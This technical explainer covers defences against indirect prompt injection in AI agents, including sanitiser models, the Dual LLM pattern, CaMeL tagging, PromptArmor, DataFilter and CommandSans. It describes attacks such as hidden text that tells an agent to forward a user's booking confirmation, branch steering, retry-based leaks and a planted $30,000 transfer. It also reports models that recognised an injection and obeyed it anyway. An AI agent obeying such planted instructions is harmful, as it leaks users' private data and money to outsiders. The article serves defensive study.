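# Sanitising untrusted content with a separate tool-less model before an AI agent reads it

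## What is a sanitising pass, and what is it meant to stop?

A sanitising pass is a protective step in software built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that take in and produce text. Some of these models can also use tools to send e-mail, run commands or make payments, and outsiders can try to steer them by planting instructions in the web pages, messages and files they read. In a sanitising pass, a second model reads this material first. It has no tools, so it can only write text. It deletes the instructions it finds, rewrites the material, or extracts the few facts the task needs, and the model with the tools works from the result.

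### How a web page can steer an agent

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as e-mail, a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The model only produces text. When that text contains a request in an agreed format, such as a request to fetch a web page, ordinary software makes the call and pastes the result into the model's context, the text it works from. The context now holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page, one after another, and the model continues with another tool call or an answer.

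Suppose a user has booked a hotel and asks an agent with access to her e-mail for the cancellation deadline. The agent finds the hotel's name in the booking confirmation in her mailbox and fetches the page with the hotel's terms. The page gives the deadline, but it also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to forward the booking confirmation to an outside address. If the agent complies, a stranger gets her name, travel dates and booking reference. She may well still get the right deadline and not notice that anything went wrong.

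A model can obey instructions on a hotel's web page because it receives instructions and data in one stream of tokens (the word fragments in which it processes text). *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) explains that the model has no reliable mechanism for telling the two apart. Developers put markers around the user's words and around the fetched page, and AI companies train models to give the two different weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the weighting is a tendency learned in training that no rule in the software enforces. Ordinary language models lack the separate channels that let a database receive a query and a customer's data without ever running the data as a command. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes careful prompting and special training as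 heuristic defences, which help but guarantee nothing.

Security researchers call the planted line an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction in content that an agent reads while working for someone other than the attacker. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model.

### Who attacks whom

Sanitising passes rest on a threat model, a set of assumptions about who the attacker is and what they can control. The user is assumed to be honest. Some of the content the agent will read is untrusted because an outsider controls it, but the outsider cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions or the software. In the hotel case, the outsider could be the hotel, a guest who left a review, or someone who broke into the site.

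The risk from a piece of text depends on who can write it and whose agent will read it. Nakibly and Babo found that both vary between parts of a project on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A project's maintainers write its README file and visitors' agents read it, so an attack there needs a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. Issues (bug reports or requests) are much more attractive to attackers, because anyone with an account can write one and the maintainers' agents read it, often with permission to change the code.

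The damage depends on what the agent can do. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) cites researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who rate a browser assistant that can only summarise as low-risk and one that can send e-mail or process payments as a high-impact target. The hotel page is dangerous because the agent that reads it can also access the mailbox.

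Two related problems fall wholly or partly outside this threat model. One is a malicious tool, such as a downloaded add-on that steals passwords when it runs, which sanitising the agent's reading does not stop. The other is a data-only attack, in which the content gives no instruction but misleads the agent through false, selected or missing facts. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish hijacking an agent's actions from distorting its judgement. To prevent hijacking, they require every action to trace back to an instruction from the authenticated user. To protect judgement, they require that J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) whenever the attacker's addition δ has no bearing on the correct answer, where J(q, d) is the agent's decision on query q after reading data d. For example, a hotel should not rise in a ranking because it added flattery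 to its page. A false cancellation date is worse because it does bear on the answer, replacing the fact the agent went to find. A sanitiser that looks for instructions would leave the false date in place, because the date is not an instruction.

### The pipeline

With a sanitising pass, the hotel request runs in this order:

1. Fetch. Ordinary code retrieves the page and converts it into some form of text.
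2. Sanitiser. The model without tools receives that text and produces a cleaned version, a rewritten version or a set of facts.
3. Acting agent. The model that holds the tools and the user's task receives the sanitiser's output in place of the page.
4. Tool call. The acting agent answers the user, or calls another tool, and whatever untrusted content comes back goes through the sanitiser in turn.

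Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit the programmer Simon Willison with the idea of separating a model with tools from a model without them, which he proposed in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

The format in which a page is fetched affects how often a model follows an injection in it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took 100 injections from real web pages and tested 13 models on summarising the pages in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when code had flattened the page to plain text, and in 1.1% when the HTML markup was left in. Part of the gap arose because about a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error when the page overflowed the model's context. But markup can also show that a line is in a comment or in invisible type. Flattening removes that evidence, so the line reads like any other sentence on the page.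 A sanitiser that receives flattened text therefore has less evidence to use than one that receives the markup.

### Delete, rewrite, extract, or only detect

A deleting sanitiser removes what it takes to be an injected instruction and leaves everything else word for word. According to Qu and colleagues, PromptArmor does this by prompting an off-the-shelf LLM to find and remove injected instructions before the agent processes the input. On the hotel page, a deleting sanitiser removes the white line and leaves the hotel's terms unchanged. It also leaves in place any injection it fails to recognise, with the wording intact.

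Rewriting replaces the whole text with a paraphrase or summary, so the acting agent reads the cancellation terms in the sanitiser's words. The attacker's exact wording is then less likely to reach the agent, but the hotel's exact wording may be lost too.

Extraction is the narrowest of the three. The sanitiser answers a fixed question. In the strictest versions it fills in a schema, which is a fixed set of typed fields, here perhaps one date and one time. Code can then reject any value that is not a date or a time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that must collect a month's invoices and e-mail them to the accounts department. A separate model looks at each file and returns only yes or no. A malicious file can still be counted as an invoice, but its author could have achieved that by supplying a real invoice. Likewise, the hotel page can use a date field only to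 supply a wrong date.

A detector only labels a page as suspicious or clean, and the surrounding system then blocks the page, warns the user or lets the page through unchanged. If the system blocks the hotel page, the user doesn't get her answer, even though the correct deadline was two lines away from the attack. A sanitiser that deletes injected instructions also has to detect them, but it must find where each one begins and ends, and it returns text that the agent can still use.

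An acting agent apparently cannot be relied on to detect injections itself and ignore them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark of attacked web pages, that some models recognise an injection when asked to classify the page but follow the same injection when carrying out the user's task. Khodayari and colleagues saw six runs in which a model pointed out the malicious instruction and complied with it anyway, in one case by switching to German. These findings are a fair argument for a separate step, since an agent cannot follow an instruction that code has already removed from its input, but they do not prove that the separate model will find the instruction.

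### How to measure the result

Tests of these defences often report three rates. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and utility under attack is the share it completes when an injection is present.

In an invented example, an agent runs the hotel task 100 times on a clean copy of the page and 100 times on the copy with the planted line. It reports the right deadline in 90 of the clean runs, so benign utility is 90%. In the attacked runs, it reports the right deadline 85 times and forwards the confirmation 30 times, so utility under attack is 85% and the attack success rate is 30%. These two rates add up to more than 100% because the agent did both in at least 15 runs. A low attack success rate means little without the two utility figures, because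 a sanitiser that always returned a blank page would reduce attack success to zero but would probably also remove most of the utility.

Chen and colleagues also define what counts as a successful attack before the test begins. They run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working environment with made-up private data, then automatically check the agent's final answer, the changes in the sandbox, or both. For the hotel page, the check would look for a message to the outside address.

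The sanitiser can let an injected instruction through (a false negative) or mistake legitimate text for an attack and remove it (a false positive). Much of the ordinary text on web pages could cause false positives because it consists of instructions. For example, a hotel's page might say that guests who wish to cancel must forward their booking confirmation to the reservations desk by 6 p.m. The sanitiser could remove this sentence because it closely resembles an injected instruction, even though an agent looking up the cancellation policy would need it.

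Models that miss fewer attacks tend to raise more false alarms. Chen and colleagues had 16 models label pages as attacked or clean, using pairs of pages that differed only in the injection. On HTML pages, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 14.3% of the clean ones and missed only about 3 or 4% of the attacked ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4.0% and missed about a fifth. The small Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged just 1.4% but missed nearly nine in ten. The miss rates are inferred from each model's overall accuracy. These rates are for detectors, which judge whole pages. A sanitiser that mistakes clean text for an attack may delete only a sentence, though that sentence may be important.

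### Injections on the public web

People do plant such lines on real web pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles about injections. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight affected pages per million.

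Most of them are unlike the hotel line. Adding finds from two search engines for internet-connected servers gave the researchers a slightly larger collection of 15,387 injections. More than half try to disrupt whatever AI system reads the page, typically by making it print random numbers. Thousands more forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or try to expose bots. Only 13 try to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. About 87% of the collection is invisible to a human visitor. The count is a lower bound, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages, and a site can show one page to an archive's crawler and another to an agent.

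Because injections are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged pages are clean. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of clean pages would flag about 40,000 of a million ordinary pages by mistake, while catching at most eight real injections. The 4% comes from a test set, not a random sample of the web, so the true ratio of false alarms to real injections could be much better than this and still be very bad.

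The malicious minority seems to be growing. Google, whose threat researchers scanned several editions of the same archive, found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, most of them still crude. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. And working agents do run into injections: Chen and colleagues identified 58,036 pages with one among those that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. (That is 5.3% of the pages they examined, but they examined pages that automatic filters had mostly picked out as suspicious, so it says nothing about the web at large.)

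The injections now in circulation rarely work, but adapting them to the target can make them much more effective. In a summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, even the small models followed at most 8% of injections, and none of those models had tools to misuse. Chen and colleagues replayed real injections against agents, and the injections succeeded on a few percent of tasks. After an automatic attacker revised the same injections in response to each agent's behaviour, the average success rate was 78.79%.

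The closest real examples to the hotel line are on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, code submissions and comments for text that GitHub does not display but an agent receives, and found 43 attacks on other people's agents. One, from July 2026, looks like an ordinary bug report to a human reader but contains hidden instructions for the project's own agent to expose an access token, a credential that lets software act on the project. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks offline, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No model carried out any once simple code, rather than a sanitising model, had stripped the hidden comments from the text. But the search covered only hidden text, and such a filter would not remove a visible instruction worded like the rest of the page.

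## What does taking away the reader's tools prevent?

An attacker who fools a sanitiser without tools cannot directly make it send an e-mail or move money. Ordinary software carries out an agent's tool calls, but no such software acts on the sanitiser's output, so even a correctly formatted request to forward an e-mail would have no effect on the mailbox.

When a single agent reads the hotel page and also has access to the mailbox, the attack succeeds if that agent obeys the instruction in the white line. With a sanitiser in front, the attack succeeds only if the sanitiser passes the instruction on in its output and the acting agent then obeys it.

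This argument assumes that text does nothing by itself, but that depends on the software that handles it. Many programs automatically load any image that a piece of text links to, and the image's address can carry private data to whoever runs the server. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) therefore says assistants should show only links and images that point to approved sites. It also helps to give the sanitiser as little data as possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a model without tools can still write any sensitive data from its prompt into its answer. A sanitiser that receives only the hotel page has none of the user's data to leak.

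### The two steps as a formula

For an attack that needs the acting agent to obey an instruction, the chance of success is

P(attack) = P(survives) × P(obeyed, given survival)

where "survives" means that the instruction is still there, in some wording, after the sanitising pass. With invented numbers, if 20% of injections survive and the acting agent obeys 10% of the survivors, the attack succeeds in 20% × 10% = 2% of cases.

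The second factor has to be conditional because the injections that get past the sanitiser are not a random sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has 100 injections, that the acting agent would obey 10 of them if it read them raw, and that the sanitiser lets 20 through. If the two models' mistakes were independent, about 2 of the 10 dangerous injections would be among those 20, which gives the 2% above. But if any wording that works on the agent also works on the sanitiser, all 10 are among the 20. The second factor is then 50%, and the attack succeeds in 10% of cases, as often as with no sanitiser, because the 80 injections the sanitiser removed would have failed anyway.

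So it is a mistake to measure the two models separately and multiply the results, probably most of all when both come from one family, since they share much of their training and so presumably many of their weaknesses. Using unrelated models should help somewhat. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a second model, typically from a different company, check how a first model had read a screenshot. They relied on earlier findings that attacks tuned against one model often fail against a very different one. They call this a best-effort defence without guarantees, and describe an image attack that gets past it by making the first model's answer look plausible to the second. Their argument also concerns attacks optimised against a particular model. An ordinary, persuasive English sentence isn't tuned to any one model, so it may well work on both more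 easily.

The sanitiser's rewording can lower or raise the second factor. A paraphrase may break a trick that depended on exact wording, but it may also make the instruction more credible, because the agent receives it in a tidy summary from a component that its developer installed.

Even if the true success rate is only 2%, attackers can try again. If 50 different injections each had an independent 2% chance, the probability of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

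### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison's 2023 proposal tries to make the second factor zero by never showing the sanitiser's text to the acting agent. The acting agent is a privileged model that receives the user's request and has the tools. A quarantined model takes the sanitiser's place. It reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the designer should assume that it may "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models. It stores every piece of untrusted content under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name.

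The hotel request would run like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the booking confirmation. The controller fetches it from the mailbox, stores it as $VAR1 and reports that $VAR1 now exists. (The confirmation is untrusted too, since an outsider wrote it.)
2. The privileged model asks for the hotel's name in $VAR1. The controller pastes the e-mail into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2.
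3. The privileged model requests the terms page for $VAR2, and the controller stores the page as $VAR3.
4. The privileged model asks for the cancellation deadline in $VAR3, and the quarantined model's answer becomes $VAR4.
5. The privileged model writes "Your cancellation deadline is $VAR4", and the controller fills in the value on the user's screen.

The white line enters a model's context only at step 4. Even if the quarantined model follows it completely, that model has no access to the mailbox and has not received the booking confirmation in this call. It can only put something bad in $VAR4, such as a wrong date or a message urging the user to forward her booking to the outside address herself. Willison warns about the second, since people do copy and paste what an assistant tells them to. But the privileged model never reads $VAR4, so it cannot follow any instructions there.

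The pattern depends on never letting unfiltered output from the quarantined model reach the privileged one. Willison allows an exception where code can verify the answer completely, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed list of categories. Schemas extend the same idea to dates, numbers and other typed fields. Willison called his own design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model wastes all the work.

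### Passing a reference and passing text

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program passes a reference. When a tool returns a value, the program stores it under a new name and writes only the name into the conversation. If the model later uses that name as an argument in a tool call, the program looks up the value just before making the call. The value passes from tool to tool without entering the model's context.

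The acting agent's input consists of the user's request and the name under which the controller stores the hotel page. That name is the same whatever the page contains, so the agent's next tool call cannot depend on the page's contents. This holds even for an agent that would obey any instruction it read, and for injections that nobody has thought of yet.

A sanitising pass of the kind described so far gives the agent a cleaned or summarised text s(d) instead. The input is now (q, s(d)), which changes with the page, so the page's author has some influence over the next call. Giving the agent a summary therefore breaks Willison's rule, even though the model that wrote the summary had no tools. Willison warned in 2023 that when one model's output goes into another's prompt, it can carry the injection along, unchanged or modified. Commenting in 2025 on the patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues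 collected, he went further and said that once a model has read an attacker's words, one should treat everything it writes as under the attacker's control.

Security researchers call the lost guarantee control-flow integrity. Foerster and colleagues define it to mean that the planner alone determines which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. A summary replaces this guarantee with a probability, which is the second factor in the formula.

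One can say exactly what would restore the guarantee. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, models an agent mathematically and writes parse(v) for the instruction, if any, that the agent's model finds in a text v. With a sanitiser σ, the condition is

parse(σ(v)) = ⊥ for every v

where ⊥ means "no instruction". In words, whatever the attacker writes, the cleaned version contains nothing that this agent would take as an order. Given that condition, Dongol proves that the agent takes exactly the steps it would take if it never obeyed untrusted content. The condition covers the sanitiser and the agent together, because an agent that treated every text as an order would defeat any sanitiser. For free text, I know of no way that tests could establish it, since they try some values of v and the condition covers all of them. Dongol's own verdict is that a sanitiser "moves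 this assumption rather than removing it".

The guarantee can also be kept if the acting agent reads the page itself but has its tools taken away. Dongol shows, under simplifying assumptions about how injections work, that an injection can't make an agent leak data if software has permanently revoked every tool the injection could call by the time of the agent's first untrusted read. If the agent reads the page and loses its e-mail tool a step later, it can still send an e-mail in between. FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is similar. It hides untrusted results behind names where it can, and if untrusted text enters its context, a policy can block consequential calls from then on.

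Designers still let the agent read the text because some tasks require it. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in her to-do app. The agent cannot choose its tools until it has read the entries. A sanitising pass is meant to make that reading safer when a reference to the text isn't enough.

### An intact plan with the attacker's value in it

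Passing references protects the choice of actions, but an attacker can still supply the values used in those actions. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this point in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (March 2025), which introduced the CaMeL system. In their example, which Willison reproduces, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

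Under the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it to him. If an attacker has planted text in the notes that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, the document goes to the attacker, even though every step runs in the planned order and the privileged model has read nothing hostile.

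The formula above doesn't describe this attack, because the attack has no second step. Once the quarantined model returns the wrong address, no model has to obey an injected instruction. The same is true of a false cancellation date. Foerster and colleagues call this a failure of data-flow security, which concerns the arguments of the calls and the values that decide which branch runs. Costa and colleagues found that without policy checks, every planner they tested, including FIDES with its hidden values, allowed practical injection attacks.

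In the original hotel request, the plan sends nothing to anyone except the user, so there is no recipient to replace. Suppose she also asks the agent to find the reservations desk's address on the hotel's page and forward her booking confirmation there to cancel. The plan now includes the action the attacker wants, so the white line only has to get the outside address into the variable meant for the reservations desk's address. The controller will then send the confirmation to the outside address. An agent working from a sanitised summary would have the same problem if the summary gave the wrong address.

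### How CaMeL tracks where a value came from

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of each value's origin. The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the longer hotel request, the program might look like this:

```
confirmation = find_booking_email()
hotel = ask_quarantined("hotel's name", confirmation)
page = fetch_terms(hotel)
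address = ask_quarantined("reservations address", page)
send_email(to=address, body=confirmation)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program one operation at a time and attaches tags, which the CaMeL paper calls capabilities, to every value. According to Foerster and colleagues, the tags record where the value came from and who may read it. The interpreter tags `page` as content from the hotel's site, and `address` inherits that tag because the interpreter computes it from `page`.

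Costa and colleagues give the general rule for combining such labels. If a program computes a value z from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔ picks the least restrictive label that is still at least as strict as both. Anything computed from a trusted and an untrusted value is untrusted. If the labels list permitted readers, ⊔ is the intersection of the lists, so a text that draws on one document open to Alice and Bob and another open only to Alice is open only to Alice.

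The quarantined model's whole answer has to carry the tags of its input, because nobody can tell which of its words came from which part of the prompt. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that older tracking methods do not carry over directly to language models because they follow values through a program's memory, whereas a model may paraphrase, summarise or translate the attacker's text until no original string remains. Tagging the entire answer is crude, but it works however the text is reworded, and nothing written on the hotel page can remove a tag the interpreter has attached.

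Just before `send_email` runs, a policy, also ordinary code, checks the tags. Here the policy might allow a private e-mail to go only to recipients the user has already approved. The outside address came from the hotel's page and is not on her list, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks her to confirm it. No model takes part in the check, so a more persuasive planted instruction would not change the result.

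However, the real reservations address came from the same page and has the same tags, so the policy blocks the legitimate e-mail too. Dongol's model of a Dual LLM agent without tags leaks the user's data. The version with CaMeL-style tags is secure against every attack the model allows, but it also blocks the legitimate reply. In practice, the user has to approve or reject the address. Willison worries that people who get many such requests will start approving all of them, and that most users aren't able to write or maintain the policies.

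CaMeL does not help with the false cancellation date. It correctly tags the date as coming from the hotel's page, but no reasonable policy would forbid showing a date to the user.

### Gaps in the tracking

A plan that branches gives the attacker some influence over which actions run. Suppose the user tells the agent to cancel a booking only if the deadline has not passed. The privileged model writes both branches in advance, but the date on the page determines which one runs. Foerster and colleagues call the deliberate use of this influence Branch Steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and left out CaMeL's policies because an action like "click here" has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the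 advertisement and lands on the attacker's site while still following its plan.

Branches can also leak secrets past the tags. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL updates a variable's tag only on the branch that runs. For example, a program might change a "public" variable only if a customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable keeps its old value and its "public" tag. That value now reveals that the balance is high, and the program can send it out. They also found that CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that nothing tracks. Whether a policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit of information, and enough retries can reveal a whole secret. Dongol's secure verdict for tagged agents also fails if the attacker can see which requests the software refused.

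Garby and colleagues respond with a small programming language in which every operation propagates the labels, and a machine-checked proof that the labels stay correct. The leaks they found in CaMeL are real, but they give an attacker less opportunity than a summary does. An attacker can exploit them only if the program has a particular structure, and the privileged model writes that program from the user's request before any of the attacker's text reaches it.

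## How does a model find and delete injected instructions?

Suppose the hotel page contains the planted white line and the hotel's own sentence, "To cancel, forward your booking confirmation to the reservations desk by 6 p.m. on the day before arrival." The user has asked only for the cancellation deadline, so a deleting sanitiser should remove the white line and keep the hotel's sentence, which contains the answer.

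### Early methods

*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two simple methods. Segmentation splits a document into sentences, runs a detector on each one and joins up the sentences that pass. Extraction uses a model trained to write out the injected instruction. Ordinary code then finds the longest run of characters that the model's output shares with the document and deletes that run from the document. Both removed some injections. Segmentation did better overall, but extraction did better on instructions at the end of a document, where injections work best.

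Extraction depends on the model copying the injected instruction exactly. If the model changes the tenth word of a twenty-word instruction, the longest run of words that matches the page covers only about half of the instruction, and the other half stays on the page. Segmentation doesn't have this problem, but its detector processes each sentence without the ones around it.

An injection may also include data along with the instruction. For example, the text of a message for the agent to send could follow the white line. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes a method that first flags the segments containing instructions and then looks for injected data, which usually comes after the instruction and doesn't fit the rest of the document.

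### PromptArmor

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an off-the-shelf model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, as the sanitiser without training it further. The sanitiser can be the same model that runs the agent. The software gives it the page and asks whether the text contains an injected prompt. If so, the model must quote the injection. Code then finds the quoted words on the page and deletes them.

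Models often get the spaces or punctuation in a quotation slightly wrong. To allow for this, the code keeps only the words of the model's answer and turns them into a regular expression, which is a search pattern. The pattern requires the same words in the same order but accepts any characters between them. For a three-word quotation it would look roughly like this, where `.*` stands for any run of characters:

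```
forward.*booking.*confirmation
```

On the hotel page, the model should quote the white line and the code should remove it. The rest of the page stays word for word, because the model never rewrites it.

If a programmer follows the description literally, though, the pattern can match too much. Suppose the model quotes the white line from "forward the booking confirmation to" up to the outside address, and the hotel's own sentence comes earlier on the page. A search from the top finds the first "forward" in the hotel's sentence, followed by "the" (inside "their"), "booking", "confirmation" and "to", then skips ahead to the address in the white line. The code then deletes everything from the hotel's "forward" to the end of the attack, including the deadline. Allowing only spaces and punctuation between the words would prevent this.

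The model can also fail by outputting too much text. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt PromptArmor, whose code was not public, to compare it with their own sanitiser. With the original prompt, the model sometimes added an explanation of where the injection was. The explanation then became part of the text being searched for, which made the matching unreliable. Wang and colleagues rewrote the prompt to require only a yes or no, followed by the injection.

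PromptArmor relies on an off-the-shelf model's own understanding of what an injection is. Shi and colleagues expect the model to notice text that looks like an instruction or has a malicious purpose. When neither is obvious, they say, the model can compare the text with the user's task and notice a mismatch. This comparison only works if the prompt includes the task, and the version that Wang and colleagues printed refers only to the data.

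GPT-3.5, an older model, did not recognise the term "prompt injection" and missed 60% of contaminated texts. Adding a definition to the prompt cut this to 16%, but raised false alarms on clean texts from almost none to 11%. Accuracy also depends on model size. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 63% of clean texts. When Shi and colleagues let it reason before answering, it instead missed 76% of contaminated texts. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no mistakes of either kind. These figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injections planted in the data. Real web pages may be harder.

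### DataFilter

Wang and colleagues' own sanitiser, DataFilter, writes out the whole page again without the injection. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on pairs of contaminated and clean text. The model receives the user's request u and the untrusted content x, and should produce x_clean, which is the same content minus the injection. Training minimises

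L(θ) = −log p_θ(x_clean | ⟨u, x⟩)

where θ stands for the model's weights and ⟨u, x⟩ for a prompt that combines the request and the content. The expression p_θ(x_clean | ⟨u, x⟩) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output. Since the model writes one token at a time, this probability is a product with one factor per token, and the loss is a sum with one penalty per token. The model pays a penalty if it is unsure about copying a harmless word. It also pays one if it leans towards copying the injection at the point where the correct output skips it.

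The training examples come from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for language models. About 19,000 of its entries contain both an instruction and a text to apply it to. To make an attacked example, Wang and colleagues take one entry's instruction u_a and text x_a, and insert another entry's instruction u′ and text x′ into x_a. When the insertion comes at the end, the example is

u = u_a, x = x_a + u′ + x′, x_clean = x_a

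The injections in the training set are therefore mostly ordinary requests. What makes them injections is that they belong to a different task.

Each entry appears once in clean form, where the correct output is an exact copy, and once with each of three kinds of attack. The first kind inserts the foreign instruction alone, the second adds a demand to ignore earlier instructions, and the third puts the instruction after a fake answer to the user's request, as if that task were finished. This makes about 76,000 examples. The injection is at the start of the text in 20% of attacked examples, at the end in 20%, and at a random point in between in the other 60%.

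Early versions of the filter had two faults. After deleting an injection, the model sometimes made up a continuation, because its original training had trained it to complete texts. Wang and colleagues countered this by shortening the legitimate text in 35% of the attacked examples, so that the correct output often breaks off abruptly. In 15% they removed the legitimate text entirely, so the correct output is empty. The model also repeated its output endlessly, which they fixed with a new marker used only to end the output.

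Agents' tools often return structured data, such as a list of files with names, owners and contents. If a model copies the whole structure, one missing bracket can make the copy unreadable. The software around DataFilter therefore takes the structure apart, filters each name and value separately, and puts it back together.

#### Why the filter sees the user's request

Deleting every imperative sentence would be the simplest filter, but it would also remove some that the user needs. AgentDojo, for example, contains an e-mail listing the week's to-do items. In an early experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a filter that did not see the user's request. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded against it, but it deleted everything that looked like an instruction, including many sentences the agent needed.

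A filter that can see the user's request can remove imperative sentences unrelated to the task and keep the others. On the hotel page, it should copy the hotel's sentence because that sentence answers the user's question about cancelling. It should leave out the white line, which is unrelated to the deadline.

The request has to be short. DataFilter works poorly when the user's message also contains tool descriptions, sample calls and policies, so developers must separate the actual question from the rest.

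An attacker can also make an injected instruction look relevant to the user's task. In one AgentDojo case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker had added a to-do item to the file telling the reader to transfer $30,000 to another account. DataFilter left the item in. Wang and colleagues explain that when the user has asked for a payment, a payment instruction in a bill is very hard to distinguish from the bill's real content. DataFilter also made the opposite error when it deleted the last steps of a carbonara recipe, apparently because they were commands ("Take the pan off the heat"). This didn't affect the user, who wanted only the ingredients for chocolate chip cookies from the same file, but someone making the carbonara would have needed those steps.

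The filter would face the same difficulty if the hotel's guest asked her agent to cancel the booking, because an injected line with a new address for the reservations desk would look highly relevant to her request.

### CommandSans

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a sanitiser that removes every instruction addressed to an AI, so it does not have to judge whether an instruction is malicious or relevant. The approach is based on an old principle of computer security, that data should not contain commands to be executed.

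CommandSans treats finding injected instructions as a labelling problem, similar to marking each word of a sentence as a noun or a verb. A model reads the text and labels each token by whether it belongs to an instruction to an AI. Code then deletes the tokens labelled as instructions.

The model is an encoder, a language model that turns a text into numerical representations of its tokens but doesn't write a reply. Das and colleagues say it is the base version of XLM-RoBERTa, which has 279 million parameters, but an appendix lists the larger version for one of the two variants they trained. It can process at most 512 tokens at a time, so the software splits longer texts into overlapping windows.

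In training, the model pays a penalty for each wrong or uncertain label. Most tokens are not part of an instruction to an AI, and a lazy model could do fairly well by marking everything as harmless. Das and colleagues prevent this with weights:

L = −Σᵢ w(yᵢ) log p(yᵢ | x)

Here yᵢ is the correct label of token i in the text x, and w(yᵢ) is larger for the rarer label. The weighting therefore penalises missing an instruction token more than wrongly marking a harmless one.

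#### Learning from harmless instructions

Das and colleagues trained the basic version without a collection of real attacks. They took 2,000 texts each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public dataset of tool-calling tasks, and OpenOrca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. Both contain many instructions to AI systems, all harmless. GPT-4 marked the instructions, and the researchers checked 100 texts from each labelling run by hand and found mistakes in fewer than 5% on average.

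(The prompt that tells GPT-4 how to label does include one attack as an example, in the style of AgentDojo, which is also one of the benchmarks that Das and colleagues later use. The encoder never sees the prompt, so this probably doesn't matter much.)

They had first tried Alpaca, the dataset used to train DataFilter, but found its texts too simple and too unlike what tools return. In one of their checks, a version trained on Alpaca alone flagged nearly every text, including clean ones. DataFilter learned well enough from the same data, perhaps because it started from a much larger model and was also given the user's request.

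Das and colleagues added about 5,400 synthetic tool outputs to the training data for a second version, marked with an asterisk. Most of these outputs contain instructions from a collection of direct prompt injections. The researchers also inserted random characters and HTML tags into this version's training texts, so that unusual spelling would be less likely to confuse it.

The CommandSans paper also tests whether the choice of target matters, using a similar model trained to find malicious injections instead of instructions to an AI. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, almost four times as many attacks succeeded with this second model as with the basic CommandSans. This result favours targeting instructions, but the models differed in more than their target. The second model was trained on different texts, with labels that marked every word of a malicious text as part of the attack.

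#### Instructions to people and to machines

Under the labelling rules, GPT-4 should not mark sentences that clearly address a human. In Das and colleagues' example, the sender of an e-mail asks the recipient, John, to post his application and pay a sum into the sender's bank account. GPT-4 leaves both requests unmarked but marks the last sentence, which instructs the e-mail assistant to summarise John's bank statements and send them to a stranger.

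The labelling prompt's example attack begins with a to-do list containing instructions to add a colleague to a chat channel and reply to a message. These instructions stay unmarked because the list belongs to a person. CommandSans is thus meant to handle to-do lists without knowing what the user asked for.

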